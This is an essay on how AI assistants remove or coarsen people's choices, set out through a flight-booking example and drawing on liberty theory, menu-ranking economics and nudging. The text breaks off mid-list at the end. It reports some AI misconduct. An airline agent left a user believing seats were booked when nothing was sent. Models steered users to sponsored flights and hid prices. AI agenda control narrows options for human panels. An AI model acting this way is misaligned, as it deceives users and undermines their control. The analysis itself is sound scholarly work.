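# Removing and Coarsening Human Choices: Two Harms of AI Assistance

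## Two ways an AI assistant can reduce choice

AI assistants are programs, most of which now run on large language models, that search, recommend, book and schedule on a person's behalf. Handing a task to one can reduce the person's choice in two ways. The assistant may remove options, or it may leave every option in place but make the person's choice among them have less influence on what happens. It is an open question whether these are two harms, one harm, or no harm unless they lead to something worse. Researchers in philosophy, economics, psychology and computer science have done work that bears on this question.

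For example, a traveller might ask an AI assistant to book one of the eight flights on her departure day, two in each of four time windows: early morning, late morning, afternoon and evening. An ideal assistant would book whichever flight she named. An assistant that removes choices refuses to book four of the flights but books any of the other four on request. An assistant that coarsens choices accepts a request for any of the eight, then books one of the two flights in that window at random. If she asks for the 9:10, she may get the 10:40, but never an evening flight.

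An option is something a person can choose to do or ask for. A request that the assistant always refuses does not count as an option, even though the traveller in the removal version can keep typing the number of a refused flight. Removal means that an option a person had is no longer available. Coarsening means that the options remain, but the person's choice among them settles the outcome less precisely or less reliably. For example, an assistant is imprecise if it always books a flight in the right window but chooses which one, and unreliable if it books the right flight nine times in ten and anything at all on the tenth. Control is the degree to which what happens depends on what the person wants and does.

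*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar sense of control, the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that would come about whatever anyone did, such as tomorrow's sunrise, and success that chance alone could produce. So a traveller who asks for the 9:10 and happens to get it from the coarsening version has what she wanted, but her request settled only the window, and she got the 9:10 within it by chance.

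At the extreme, coarsening becomes removal. If an assistant chooses between the 9:10 and 10:40 flights by a weighted random draw, the probability of the 10:40 could gradually rise from one half to one. The user could then no longer get the 9:10, even though the assistant would still accept requests for it. An accepted request is therefore weak evidence that the option is still available.

"Coarsening" is not a settled term for this kind of loss, and economists already use the word for something else. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) use it to mean that an adviser sorts its signals into fewer categories before passing them on. They asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny loan applications. Some saw an AI model's risk score as a probability, while others learned only whether the score was above or below a threshold. With the threshold at 50%, the level set by the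 theory, the specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate than colleagues who saw the full probability, and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI help. The design coarsened the information the specialists received, but they still made the final decision, and the effect of an approval or a denial was not blurred. In the flight example, the blurring happens between the traveller's request and her ticket.

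### From a want to a result

It is easier to see where each loss occurs in a chain where a goal leads to an action and the action leads to an outcome. Each of these two links can be strong or weak.

Psychologists have long made similar distinctions. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, analysed more than a hundred terms for control, partly by separating the agents, means and ends involved. Little, Oettingen and Stetsenko (1995) used an interview with separate questions for schoolchildren about whether a means such as effort brings about good marks, whether they have that means, and whether they expect to get the marks. A pupil may be sure that effort leads to good marks and still doubt that she can make the effort. Such interviews record beliefs about control, which can be wrong, whereas the chain describes the control people actually have. Skinner draws the same distinction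 between subjective and objective control.

Removal deletes actions from the middle of the chain, while coarsening keeps the actions but weakens a link before or after them. Coarsening can arise in at least three places.

One way an assistant can coarsen a choice is through an interface that doesn't let the user say exactly what she wants. Imagine that the travel assistant took only a time window and chose the flight itself. The traveller wants the 9:10, but can only ask for "late morning". If she could name flights before, four vague requests have replaced eight precise ones. This is still better described as coarsening than as removal, because all eight flights can still come up, but she can no longer say which one she wants. The weak link is the one from her goal to her action. Chin and colleagues list insufficient granularity among the ways sensing can fail in a control loop (the cycle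 of sensing, deciding and intervening by which a system pursues a goal), and an assistant that registers only "late morning" senses its user's wishes too coarsely in this way.

An AI assistant can also reduce choice by substituting its own choice, or its own inaction, for what the person asked. The person's action then no longer determines the outcome. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which examines failures behind apparently successful agent runs, describes a test conversation with an airline agent. The user asked for business class on the whole trip, and the agent offered a mix of cabins. The user insisted, agreed to a price of $474 and told the agent to go ahead. The agent then sent no command to the booking system. By the end, the user believed that three passengers had new seats and nine free bags, but nothing had changed.

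Commercial pressure produces a milder form of this harm. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants, with an instruction that encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it. When choosing between a cheap flight and a sponsored one almost twice as expensive, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. When a user asked to buy from a particular airline that was not a sponsor, every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least occasionally, and Grok 4.1 did so in every trial. Users can decline these recommendations, so the assistant puts pressure on their choice without removing it.

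The remaining source is lost skill. A traveller who has let the assistant book everything for five years may no longer know how to compare fares or read the conditions on a ticket. The airline's website is still open to her, but she can no longer use it to get the trip she wants. Chin and colleagues call this de-skilling and count it among the ways AI can reduce human control. Studies that look at a single moment can easily miss it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, deliberately leaves capacities out of its definition, because a situation can disempower people whose abilities are intact. Privacy restrictions also confined the analysis to single transcripts, where a skill that fades over years would hardly show.

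The chain is limited because it takes the want as given. *Who's in Charge?* also considers a user whom an assistant unconsciously pressures into a different view of what matters. If the assistant talks the traveller into preferring evenings and then books her an evening flight, both links work perfectly, but she may still have lost something. Chin and colleagues avoid this limit by counting goal-setting as part of control.

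### Hidden, costly, misdescribed and unnoticed options

Real assistants seldom refuse outright or toss coins. More often an option sits somewhere between available and gone.

An assistant might never list a particular flight but still book it if the traveller gave its number. If she has a practical way to find out about the flight, she still has the option, but she doesn't act on her goal because she doesn't know to ask for the flight that meets it. This is coarsening. If she has no way to find out, the flight might as well not exist for her, and removal is the better word. Conversation makes it easy to hide information. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing travel assistants, points out that a reader can scan a ranked list of ten options and discount the one tagged "sponsored", but when a model compresses the ten into one sentence, there is no place for the tag.

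The value of a hidden option depends on how hard it is to uncover, and sometimes a one-sentence request is enough. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the sponsored-flight study with an added 30-token user prompt that asked for a neutral comparison table first. The average rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-source models, and from 53.0% to zero across two OpenAI models. This is clearly a case of coarsening, because the better answer was still available on request, but that doesn't help a user who has no reason to think of asking.

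Making an option harder to get is better described as partly removing it than as coarsening it. Suppose the assistant will book the 9:10 flight only after a forty-minute call and a fee. If the traveller accepts both, she gets exactly the flight she named, so neither link has become noisy. Under a strict yes-or-no test of availability, she loses nothing until she can't afford the fee. *Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom* (Côté, 2020) rejects that test and treats availability as a matter of degree. Côté starts with people whose lack of willpower makes some alternatives much harder to pursue, but extends the idea to obstacles of any kind. On his account, the fee removes part of the option, and a higher fee removes more.

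Misdescription leaves an option available but misleads the user about what it is. If the assistant presents the 9:10 as a direct flight when it stops twice, a traveller who wants a direct flight will ask for the 9:10 and get it. The error is again at the first link, between what she wants and what she does to get it. Misdescription doesn't usually involve an outright lie. The models that Wu and colleagues tested rarely lied about a flight's features, but some concealed prices when the comparison would hurt the sponsor, and some described the sponsored flight in much more flattering terms.

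A traveller may also fail to notice an option that nobody hid. If the assistant lists all eight flights and she stops reading after three, she will not take any of the other five, and her position can look just as it would if the assistant had concealed them. Whether she has lost anything depends on what she would have noticed otherwise.

### Lost compared with what

Every claim that an assistant has reduced someone's choice has to compare their options with a reference condition, which is the situation without the assistant or with a different one. The removal version of the assistant, which offers four flights, takes away four compared with an airline website that sells all eight, but adds two compared with a high-street agent who could sell only two.

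The literature on harm has the same structure. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the standard philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and replaces "without it" with a specified default. The default might be a placebo when judging a drug, or standard care when judging a negligent doctor. The paper's leading example shows that two treatments with the same survival rate can differ in harm. Half the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but half of those killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so it harms one patient in ten, while the first harms nobody. Similarly, two AI assistants might get equal shares of travellers onto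 the flights they want, while one of them fails people who used to manage on their own.

Choosing the reference condition is difficult. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three possible reference conditions, called baselines, for artificial agents that learn by trial and error.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Using it counts every later change against the agent, whoever caused it. In one toy environment, an agent with this baseline pulls a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. Similarly, a travel assistant would be held responsible for every flight an airline had cancelled since the assistant was installed.

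A more natural baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This resolves the sushi case but creates an odd incentive. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of the belt then puts it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The third baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. It removes that incentive, but it misses delayed effects unless one also simulates the later results of both acting and doing nothing at that step.

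The choice of comparison matters when people lose skills. After five years of having the assistant book everything, the traveller may be able to do very little if it stopped working today, so compared with that, the assistant looks like a pure gain. The loss appears when we consider what she could do if she had never had it. Judging an assistant only by its latest step will tend to make it look too good if people have come to depend on it.

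The reference condition also has to specify whose choice is at stake, because the person who loses choice may be the user or a bystander who never chose the assistant. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange its own work. They measure a bystander's loss against a reference assistant in the same setting, such as one that acts at random. In their simulated grid worlds, an assistant that only tries to help its user often causes such losses.

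### Four views

Part of the disagreement about removal and coarsening comes from an older disagreement about liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* contrasts liberty as the number of doors open to a person with liberty as the person's own control over where they go, a distinction that Isaiah Berlin made famous in 1958. The two distinctions match only loosely, because control in that tradition largely means mastering one's own passions, and a traveller who has done that can still end up with the wrong ticket.

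One view is that only lost options count, so the removal version of the assistant wrongs the traveller but the coarsening version, which accepts all eight requests, does not. Another is that control matters too, so she can lose something valuable while every option stays open, and this loss is distinct from losing options. A third view is that removal and coarsening both reduce a single quantity, her power to get what she might want, so with suitable numbers the two versions reduce it equally. A fourth is that neither is a harm in itself, and only how well things go for her in the end matters.

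## The view that only lost options count

On the strictest version of this view, an assistant reduces a person's freedom only when it makes something impossible for her. It may oversell one flight or put another at the bottom of a long list, but as long as she can still choose either, she is as free as before.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, traces the view that only lost options count to Thomas Hobbes. Pettit distinguishes three ways to hinder a choice. Prevention removes an option, a penalty replaces it with a worse one, and deception misrepresents it. Hobbes held that only prevention takes away freedom, and only when it blocks the option the person prefers. Isaiah Berlin objected that this last condition would let a prisoner free himself by learning to like prison. Under the same condition, an assistant that refused to book evening flights could restore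 a traveller's freedom by persuading her to prefer morning ones.

The modern version of this view doesn't refer to preferences. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, names Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer as its main defenders. They hold that a person's degree of freedom depends on the range of bodily movements open to her, and that only physical prevention removes a movement from that range. Steiner also proposed a measure of freedom, which Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) describe in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of how economists compare menus. For a given list of actions, the measure is *n*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* is the number of actions the person is free to do and *m* is the number she is not. On a list of eight flights, a traveller scores 4/8 with the removal version of the travel assistant and 2/8 with the high-street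 agent who could sell only two.

The ratio doesn't depend on why an option is missing. Barberà and colleagues give the example of someone who can't become a footballer. It seems to matter whether the state bars him because he is black or a physical handicap rules the career out, yet his menu is the same in both cases. With assistants, the choice of reference condition partly accounts for this difference. If the reference condition is the airline's own website, a sold-out flight is missing there too, so it wouldn't count as an option the assistant removed.

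### Steering that forbids nothing

A related claim about freedom is central to what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call libertarian paternalism. Whoever arranges a menu can influence what people pick through its order, defaults and wording. The way options are arranged and presented is called choice architecture. Nissan-Rozen's *Libertarian Paternalism and Susan Hurley's Political Philosophy* quotes Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 definition of a nudge as a feature of the choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives".

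In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein describes such steering as preserving freedom of choice. One of his examples is a GPS device, which picks the route to a destination the driver has named. Another is Edna, a professor who thinks her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but never got around to joining. When the university starts enrolling everyone automatically, she stays in and is glad. She could have opted out, so on this account the change took away none of her freedom.

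Thaler and Sunstein's position differs slightly from Hobbes's. A heavy fee on the 9:10 flight would fail their test because it changes the traveller's incentives, even though it does not block the flight. They also do not think a nudge is acceptable merely because it forbids nothing. Sunstein judges nudges by whether they improve people's welfare, with people's own judgements as a good but imperfect guide. So one can accept the claim about freedom and still object to an assistant that steers travellers to sponsored flights, on the ground that the travellers end up paying more.

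### Why prevention is an attractive test

Anyone can check whether an option is missing. A tester can ask the removal version for each of the eight flights and record which four it refuses. Acceptance is little proof that the assistant will book that flight, so the tester has to follow each accepted request until a ticket is issued. None of this requires interviewing travellers or having a theory of what they want.

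Claims about steering are much harder to check. To show that an assistant made a choice less the traveller's own, someone has to say what she would have chosen otherwise, and sometimes there may be no answer. Sunstein imagines a woman called Mary who prefers whichever health insurance plan she is enrolled in by default, whether it is the cheap Bronze plan or the expensive Gold one. No investigator could find out which plan she really wanted, because the default produced the preference. But it is easy to establish that she could have had either plan in both cases. Sunstein thinks choosing between the defaults requires some judgement about her welfare. A defender of the prevention-only view can agree, and add that Mary is equally free under either default.

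Counting only lost options also sets a boundary on what reduces freedom. Every assistant has to order its lists and word its answers somehow, so if any influence on a choice reduced freedom, every assistant would reduce it all the time, and the complaint could not be used to tell good assistants from bad ones. Practical rules follow directly from this boundary, such as "keep an opt-out" and "keep a human override." An engineer can build both features, and a regulator can test them by trying them.

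The boundary depends, however, on telling an option from its setting, which Nissan-Rozen shows is harder than it sounds. Thaler and Sunstein suggest making a prenuptial agreement the default for couples about to marry. That removes nothing if signing the agreement is the same option whether or not it is the default. But a couple might reasonably care about the difference, perhaps because signing something that most people don't sign looks like distrust. If so, the government has replaced one option with another. Schiphol airport had a small fly painted on its urinals to improve men's aim, and even this removes an option for anyone who minds urinating on pictures of living creatures.

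According to Nissan-Rozen, Sunstein answers that people usually agree about whether two options are the same in particular cases, even without a general criterion. That seems right for flights, which we can identify well enough by number, date and price. It is less convincing when an assistant talks its user through a decision, because it is unclear whether booking the 9:10 flight after two warnings against it is the same option as booking it without them.

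### Counting options

If lost options are all that matters, it should be possible to say which of two menus leaves a person freer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible assumptions leave only one way to do this:

- **Indifference:** any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
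- **Expansion:** a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The ranking must also be transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C.

With flights at 7:00, 9:10, 10:40 and 19:30, indifference means that a menu with only the 7:00 ties with a menu with only the 9:10. By independence, adding the 10:40 to both preserves the tie, so {7:00, 10:40} ties with {9:10, 10:40}. Likewise, the 10:40 alone ties with the 19:30 alone, and adding the 9:10 to each shows that {9:10, 10:40} ties with {9:10, 19:30}. By transitivity, {7:00, 10:40} then ties with {9:10, 19:30}, although they have no flight in common. The same steps show that all menus of two flights tie, then all menus of three, then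 all menus of four, and so on.

By expansion, {7:00, 9:10} offers more freedom than {7:00}. If the 10:40 is added to both, the resulting menu of three still offers more freedom than the menu of two. Since all menus of three offer equal freedom, and so do all menus of two, any three flights offer more freedom than any two. The general rule is that menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|, where |A| and |B| are the numbers of options in each menu, regardless of what those options are.

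Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle", and van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reports that they saw the result as a sort of impossibility theorem, a sign that one of the assumptions had to be dropped. In their own example, indifference implies that having only a train gives as much freedom of choice as having only a blue car. If a red car is added to both, independence implies that a choice between a train and a red car gives as much freedom as a choice between a blue car and a red car, which hardly anyone believes. They blamed independence because it doesn't account for how much the added option resembles the existing ones.

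The same thing happens with the travel assistant. Suppose one removal version keeps one flight in each of the four time windows, while another keeps both flights in each of the two morning windows and refuses everything after noon. Each offers four flights, so they are equally good if we judge only by the number of options. A company required to offer a certain number of options could do so with near-duplicates.

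### Weighing options by variety

An obvious fix is to let an option add more freedom when it differs more from the others, but this is hard to do consistently. Van Hees shows that a natural attempt quickly fails. He replaces independence with a rule that takes differences into account. If the same option is added to two equally free menus, the menu it differs from more becomes the freer one. If one menu is already freer, it stays freer when the new option differs from it at least as much as from the other menu. He first measures how much an option differs from a menu by comparing it with the most similar option in that menu.

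Suppose that flights leave at 8, 10, 12 and 2 o'clock, and that a flight adds more to a menu the farther it is from the closest flight already there. A menu with only the 8 ranks equal to one with only the 2. Adding the 12 to both puts {8, 12} ahead of {12, 2}, because the 12 is four hours from the 8 and two from the 2. Adding the 10 next keeps {8, 10, 12} ahead of {10, 12, 2}, because the 10 is two hours from the closest flight in each menu. But adding the 10 first puts {10, 2} ahead of {8, 10}, because the 10 is closer to the 8 than to the 2. Adding the 12 then leaves {10, 12, 2} ahead of {8, 10, 12}, which contradicts the first ranking. Measuring by the farthest flight produces a similar contradiction, and so do the other measures van Hees examines.

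Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe take a different approach, which Bervoets and Gravel (2006) summarise in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*. They give each attribute a value and score a menu by adding up the values of all the attributes that at least one of its options has. If each flight is worth 1 and each time window is worth 3, all eight flights together score 20. The version with one flight per window scores 16, while the version with four morning flights scores 10 because it loses two windows.

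This method gives the right result where counting did not, but someone has to choose the weights. A menu with all six flights from three windows scores 15, just below the 16 for a menu with one flight in each of the four windows. If a window were worth 1 instead of 3, the six-flight menu would score higher, 9 to 8. Bervoets and Gravel doubt that biologists, who face the same problem with species, know enough to set such weights. A travel regulator would probably have to set them by convention.

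Some defenders of the view do not want the repair. Carter argues that the variety of a person's options does not affect how free she is, and later suggests that properly distinguishing freedom from freedom of choice could help settle disputes about similarity (Carter 2004). Someone who agrees with Carter can accept that two cars offer a poorer choice than a car and a train, but deny that they offer less freedom.

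### Weighing options by value

Amartya Sen argued against the indifference assumption instead. Barberà and colleagues quote his example of a man going home from the office who in one case may only hop on one leg and in the other may only walk. He has one option in each case, but Sen thought it absurd to call him equally free in both, since he would much rather walk. Sen concluded that effective freedom can't be separated from preferences.

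That reply gives up much of what made the view attractive, because measuring a loss now requires knowing what the person wants. It also brings back something like the problem of Berlin's prisoner, whose menu would improve as his tastes adapted. Robert Sugden, first with Jones and later in *The Metric of Opportunity* (1998), proposed a middle position that counts the preferences a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position, whatever the chooser actually prefers. An option is significant if at least one such person would like it best of everything on the menu. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged.

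Jones and Sugden proved that these two rules contradict the indifference assumption. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to a menu that contains only hopping increases freedom, so {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}. Adding hopping to a menu that contains only walking leaves freedom unchanged, so {walk, hop} offers the same freedom as {walk}. Therefore {walk} offers more freedom than {hop}, but under the indifference assumption they offer the same amount. Sugden himself saw a problem with the rule about significant options. If choice is valuable because it exercises a person's judgement, then adding one obviously superior flight to three evenly matched ones could leave her with less to decide.

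Nehring and Puppe started with rankings of menus by freedom and derived possible preferences from them. They studied rankings in which a menu never offers less freedom than any part of it, and an option that adds freedom to a menu also adds freedom to any part of that menu. They showed that, with finitely many options, every such ranking behaves as if it were based on a list of possible preferences, and new options add freedom only if at least one preference on the list ranks one of them above everything already on the menu. Simply counting options satisfies both conditions, so although it seems to ignore preferences, it amounts to assuming that each option might be someone's favourite.

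The prevention-only view can survive most of this criticism if it claims less. Deciding whether four varied flights give a person more freedom than six similar ones requires judgements about variety or value. But the usual complaint about an assistant is that it offers only some of the options that used to be available, and we can tell without weighing those options that the person has not gained any freedom. On Sugden's account, she may not have lost any either if no reasonable person would have chosen the missing flights, though whoever removed them would have to defend that claim.

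### Options removed before anyone decides

Removal can happen outside the moment of choice. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models how groups of people lose influence over collective decisions. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, and especially the idea of a decisive coalition, which is a set of participants who can settle the outcome if they agree.

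They describe three pathways. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own and become members of decisive coalitions. In agenda control, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. For example, an AI system might cut a list of two hundred job candidates to five before a hiring panel chooses. Humans still cast every vote on the panel, but the other 195 candidates cannot get the job.

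On the prevention-only view, this is clearly a loss, at least where the panel can't consider anyone off the list. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the pathways because people would not even know about the options the AI excluded. This weakens the argument from public checking. An outsider with all two hundred applications can see which ones are missing, but the panel can't, so a rule for this case would have to require a record of what the system left out.

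Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. This is similar to "keep a human override", and an inspector could check it from the outside. But it would not stop agenda control, since an all-human panel can still choose from a list that an AI system has shortened. Boudreaux also proposes monitoring how often people override AI recommendations. A strict defender of the prevention-only view would have no use for that figure, because an unused override is still an available option, though whether it protects anyone is partly an empirical question.

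### What follows for the coarsening assistant

The coarsening version of the travel assistant accepts all eight requests, so if options are things a person can ask for, it removes none. Steiner's ratio is 8/8, the same as for the airline's website, and the score by attributes is the full 20. A defender of the view therefore has to say that the traveller who asked for the 9:10 and got the 10:40 has lost no freedom, though she may have lost a morning and may have a good claim against the company.

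Counting the flights she can be sure of getting would change the result completely. The coarsening version would then offer none of the eight, against four for the removal version. But this would make reliability part of what it means to have an option, and checking which requests the assistant accepts would no longer be enough. (A related reply, which treats "ask for the 9:10 and get it" as an option in its own right, leads towards the view that both harms are one loss of power.)

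The economic work on menus mostly leaves such cases out. Barberà and colleagues note that much of it assumes the agent can have any option "by simply choosing to have it". They sort the research partly by whether the person chooses from the set or the outcome is left to chance, but here the traveller chooses the window and the flight is left to chance. Some later work covers imperfect control. For instance, *Neutral freedom and freedom as control* extends the ranking of menus to people who choose among lotteries.

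The prevention-only view is hardest to accept when the draw is weighted. Suppose a traveller who requests the 9:10 flight has a one in two chance of getting it, and that chance falls to one in a thousand. On this view she has lost no freedom, because she could still get the flight. If the chance then falls to zero, she loses a whole option, although her chance of getting the flight has dropped by only a tenth of a percentage point.

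## The view that control matters as well as options

If a traveller's chance of getting the flight she asks for fell from one in two to one in a thousand, most people would say she had lost something, even though she could still ask for that flight. On the view that control matters as well as options, they are right, and this loss differs in kind from losing an option. Defenders of the view can agree that removing options is a harm, but they must show that a person can lose something serious while keeping all her options, and say what she has lost.

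### Which hindrances are coarsening

Pettit's three ways of hindering a choice are a useful test. Removal means much the same for him as in the flight example, and in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) he includes agenda-setting under it. Misrepresentation, as with the two-stop flight presented as direct, coarsens the link between what a person wants and what she does.

Replacement is harder to classify. For Pettit, a penalty replaces an option only if the person cares about the penalty. A fee on the 9:10 flight can meet that condition without coarsening the choice. But in the 2026 paper, raising the probability that an option will have a consequence the person cares about, typically an unwelcome one, also counts as replacement. That fits the coarsening version of the travel assistant, where a request for the 9:10 carries a one in two chance of getting the 10:40. If the traveler would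 mind the later flight, the assistant has replaced her option with a lottery between the two flights.

Pettit also holds that two forms of an option count as one if the person doesn't care about any difference between them. His example is someone who only wants to express a view to a newspaper, for whom a letter and an email are the same option. With the coarsening assistant, requests for the 9:10 and the 10:40 lead to the same draw, so the difference between the requests no longer matters to the traveller. By this count, her eight options have become four, one for each time window. The removal version would also leave her four, though they would be more specific. The same rule supports the company if she never cared which late-morning flight she took, because the two flights were then one option from the start and she loses nothing through the draw.

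So coarsening can be a kind of replacement. But replacement covers two different losses. A fee makes an option more expensive, while a random draw makes it less precise, and lowering the fee doesn't make the option any more precise.

Pettit thinks it obvious that replacing or misrepresenting an option reduces a person's freedom in that choice. As he reports, those who hold that only prevention counts can reply that a penalty prevents the person from taking the option while escaping the penalty, so it may reduce their overall freedom. The same reply works for the draw, which prevents the traveller from requesting the 9:10 and being sure of getting it. The two sides then agree that she is less free and differ mainly over how to describe the loss.

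Pettit counts only what an agent does knowingly as interference. If a software fault scrambles the bookings, nobody has interfered with the traveller, though she ends up with the same wrong ticket. He treats such obstacles as limits on a person's capacity to choose, a capacity that freedom presupposes. The distinction affects whom she can blame more than how much control she has.

### The doorkeeper

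Pettit's main concern is a case that involves neither removal nor coarsening. Isaiah Berlin compared options to doors and held that a choice is free only if every door is open, including those the person has no wish to use. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them at will, so people can walk through only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this domination, where another agent has the power to interfere in a choice more or less at will, whether or not the agent uses it. One of his examples is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time.

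A travel company could be in the same position. Suppose its assistant books any of the eight flights exactly as asked, but the company could change the assistant's instructions at any time. The traveller has every option, and her request determines exactly which ticket she gets. A tester could make a thousand bookings and find nothing wrong. If the traveller has lost anything, it is her independence from the company's goodwill.

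For Pettit, this complaint applies only if the dominating party knows that it has the power, although the dominated person need not know. Domination of a choice may always be bad to some extent, but it is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, communicating with others or moving home. People may not need protection against trivial penalties. By this standard, a company whose assistant only books flights has little power over its user, especially if the airline's website still works. A company whose assistant handles all of someone's correspondence, money and appointments has much more power over her.

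Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, considers the related objection that governments gain "alien control" when they steer their citizens' choices. Alien control is power to influence a person's life that the person does not control in turn. This definition suggests a partial remedy for assistants, since a traveller who can read and change her assistant's instructions has some control over the power it gives others.

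### Shaping a person's choices

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that someone can lose control over her own thinking while her options stay the same. Their essay, *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (quoted at length in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*), distinguishes freedom, in the narrow sense of which alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, the extent to which she controls her own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives employees a new option. If the employer designs the plan around their known weaknesses so that they will save more, this leaves their freedom virtually unaffected but pushes them by means other than rational persuasion, so what they do partly reflects the employer's tactics.

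Hausman and Welch think that laws requiring seat belts are justified, but they reject the inference that such a push, being milder than a law, must be easier to justify. They imagine that subliminal messages work well and that the government requires television stations to flash "Brush your teeth!" during popular programmes. A driver who resents the seat-belt law but buckles up has still chosen to do so, from a smaller set of options, whereas a viewer who brushes his teeth because of the message has not chosen in the same way. Hausman and Welch find shaping choices "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it lessens people's control over their own evaluations. In a passage that Gingerich (2015) quotes, they say that attempts to undermine this control are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as overt coercion.

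The example shows that shaping can be worse than coercion, but much of the example's force comes from the viewer's inability to notice the message. The driver knows how the law constrains her and can campaign against it. Likewise, a traveller whose assistant refuses to book evening flights knows about the refusal and can go elsewhere, while a traveller whose assistant steers him towards a sponsor may never find out. Disclosing the influence would remove some of this difference.

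One reply is that some shaping is unavoidable, since every assistant has to list flights in some order. Hausman and Welch accept this and say that shaping must be permissible where nobody can avoid it. They add that a choice is arguably no less a person's own if similar quirks would have affected it anyway. They also see little threat in measures that counteract such quirks without favouring any option, such as a cooling-off period. Sunstein goes further in *The Ethics of Nudging*, arguing that some nudges promote autonomy, partly because they free people's limited time and attention for their most important concerns. For example, a traveller who doesn't have to compare baggage rules has more time to decide whether to take the trip.

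Hausman and Welch still see an important difference between intentionally shaping people's choices and influencing them in other ways. They say calculated shaping imposes one agent's will on another, even when people would have chosen just as badly without it. On this view, an assistant that lists flights by departure time does nothing wrong, although the order affects what people choose. But an assistant that puts the sponsor's flight first because people tend to take the first one is using their inattention for the company's purposes.

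In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch tries to explain what is missing even when a nudge helps someone. He imagines that he keeps kosher but is sometimes tempted by the bacon in a cafeteria. The owner moves it away from eye level, and he doesn't take it. He could have taken it without extra effort, so the decision was still his, which Enoch calls sovereignty. He also acted in line with his deep commitments, which Enoch calls non-alienation. But he kept to those commitments largely because of where the bacon was, rather than because the decision was his. Enoch compares this to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke. The traveller who asks for the 9:10 and gets it in a random draw is in a similar position, except that the connection between her decision and what happens breaks after her request, while the diner's breaks before he acts.

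Enoch agrees that there is no neutral place to put the bacon. His test is whether a good explanation of the diner's choice has to mention the owner's intervention. He treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A default that almost everyone keeps merely because it is the default takes away more autonomy than a weak one, and a nudge that the cafeteria announces at the door typically takes away less than a hidden one. If the owner had put the bacon there for no particular reason, the effect on the diner would have been the same, but Enoch thinks the diner would usually lose no significant autonomy, because the placement would not stand out as an explanation. He denies that a nudged act belongs to the nudger, since an act can have several authors and some social structures may nudge people without anyone intending it.

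Enoch admits that which explanation stands out depends on who is asking, which makes the test awkward to apply to an assistant. The assistant's designers might explain a traveller's booking by how the flights were ranked, while her colleagues would mention her eleven o'clock meeting. It is easier to check whether she would have chosen differently if she had wanted something different. Suppose one traveller prefers mornings and another prefers evenings, and the assistant steers both into booking a sponsored afternoon flight. Their preferences had little influence on what they booked, so this is coarsening at the first link. If each traveller instead books the flight they prefer regardless of the list's order, the order does them little harm.

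This check works only when steering doesn't change what people want. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) examines cases where an assistant does change what people want, especially in decisions that shape a whole life. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, for whom it means facing a transformative and often irreversible decision as one's own. Someone can select an option without opting, for instance by following the career path that a system ranks highest without asking why it seems desirable. According to Ji, people can have the illusion of having opted even when they have many options. In one of the paper's examples, a student chose computer science when AI seemed to make it valuable, then saw AI reorganise the entry-level jobs. The argument is conceptual, and the example doesn't show that the student's capacity to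 choose got weaker, since a bad forecast could have led to the same regret.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

The definition of control that Chin and colleagues propose covers both kinds of case, because it includes setting goals as well as achieving them. They give four requirements for being in control:

- The person can set goals, and change them when they fail or stop being useful.
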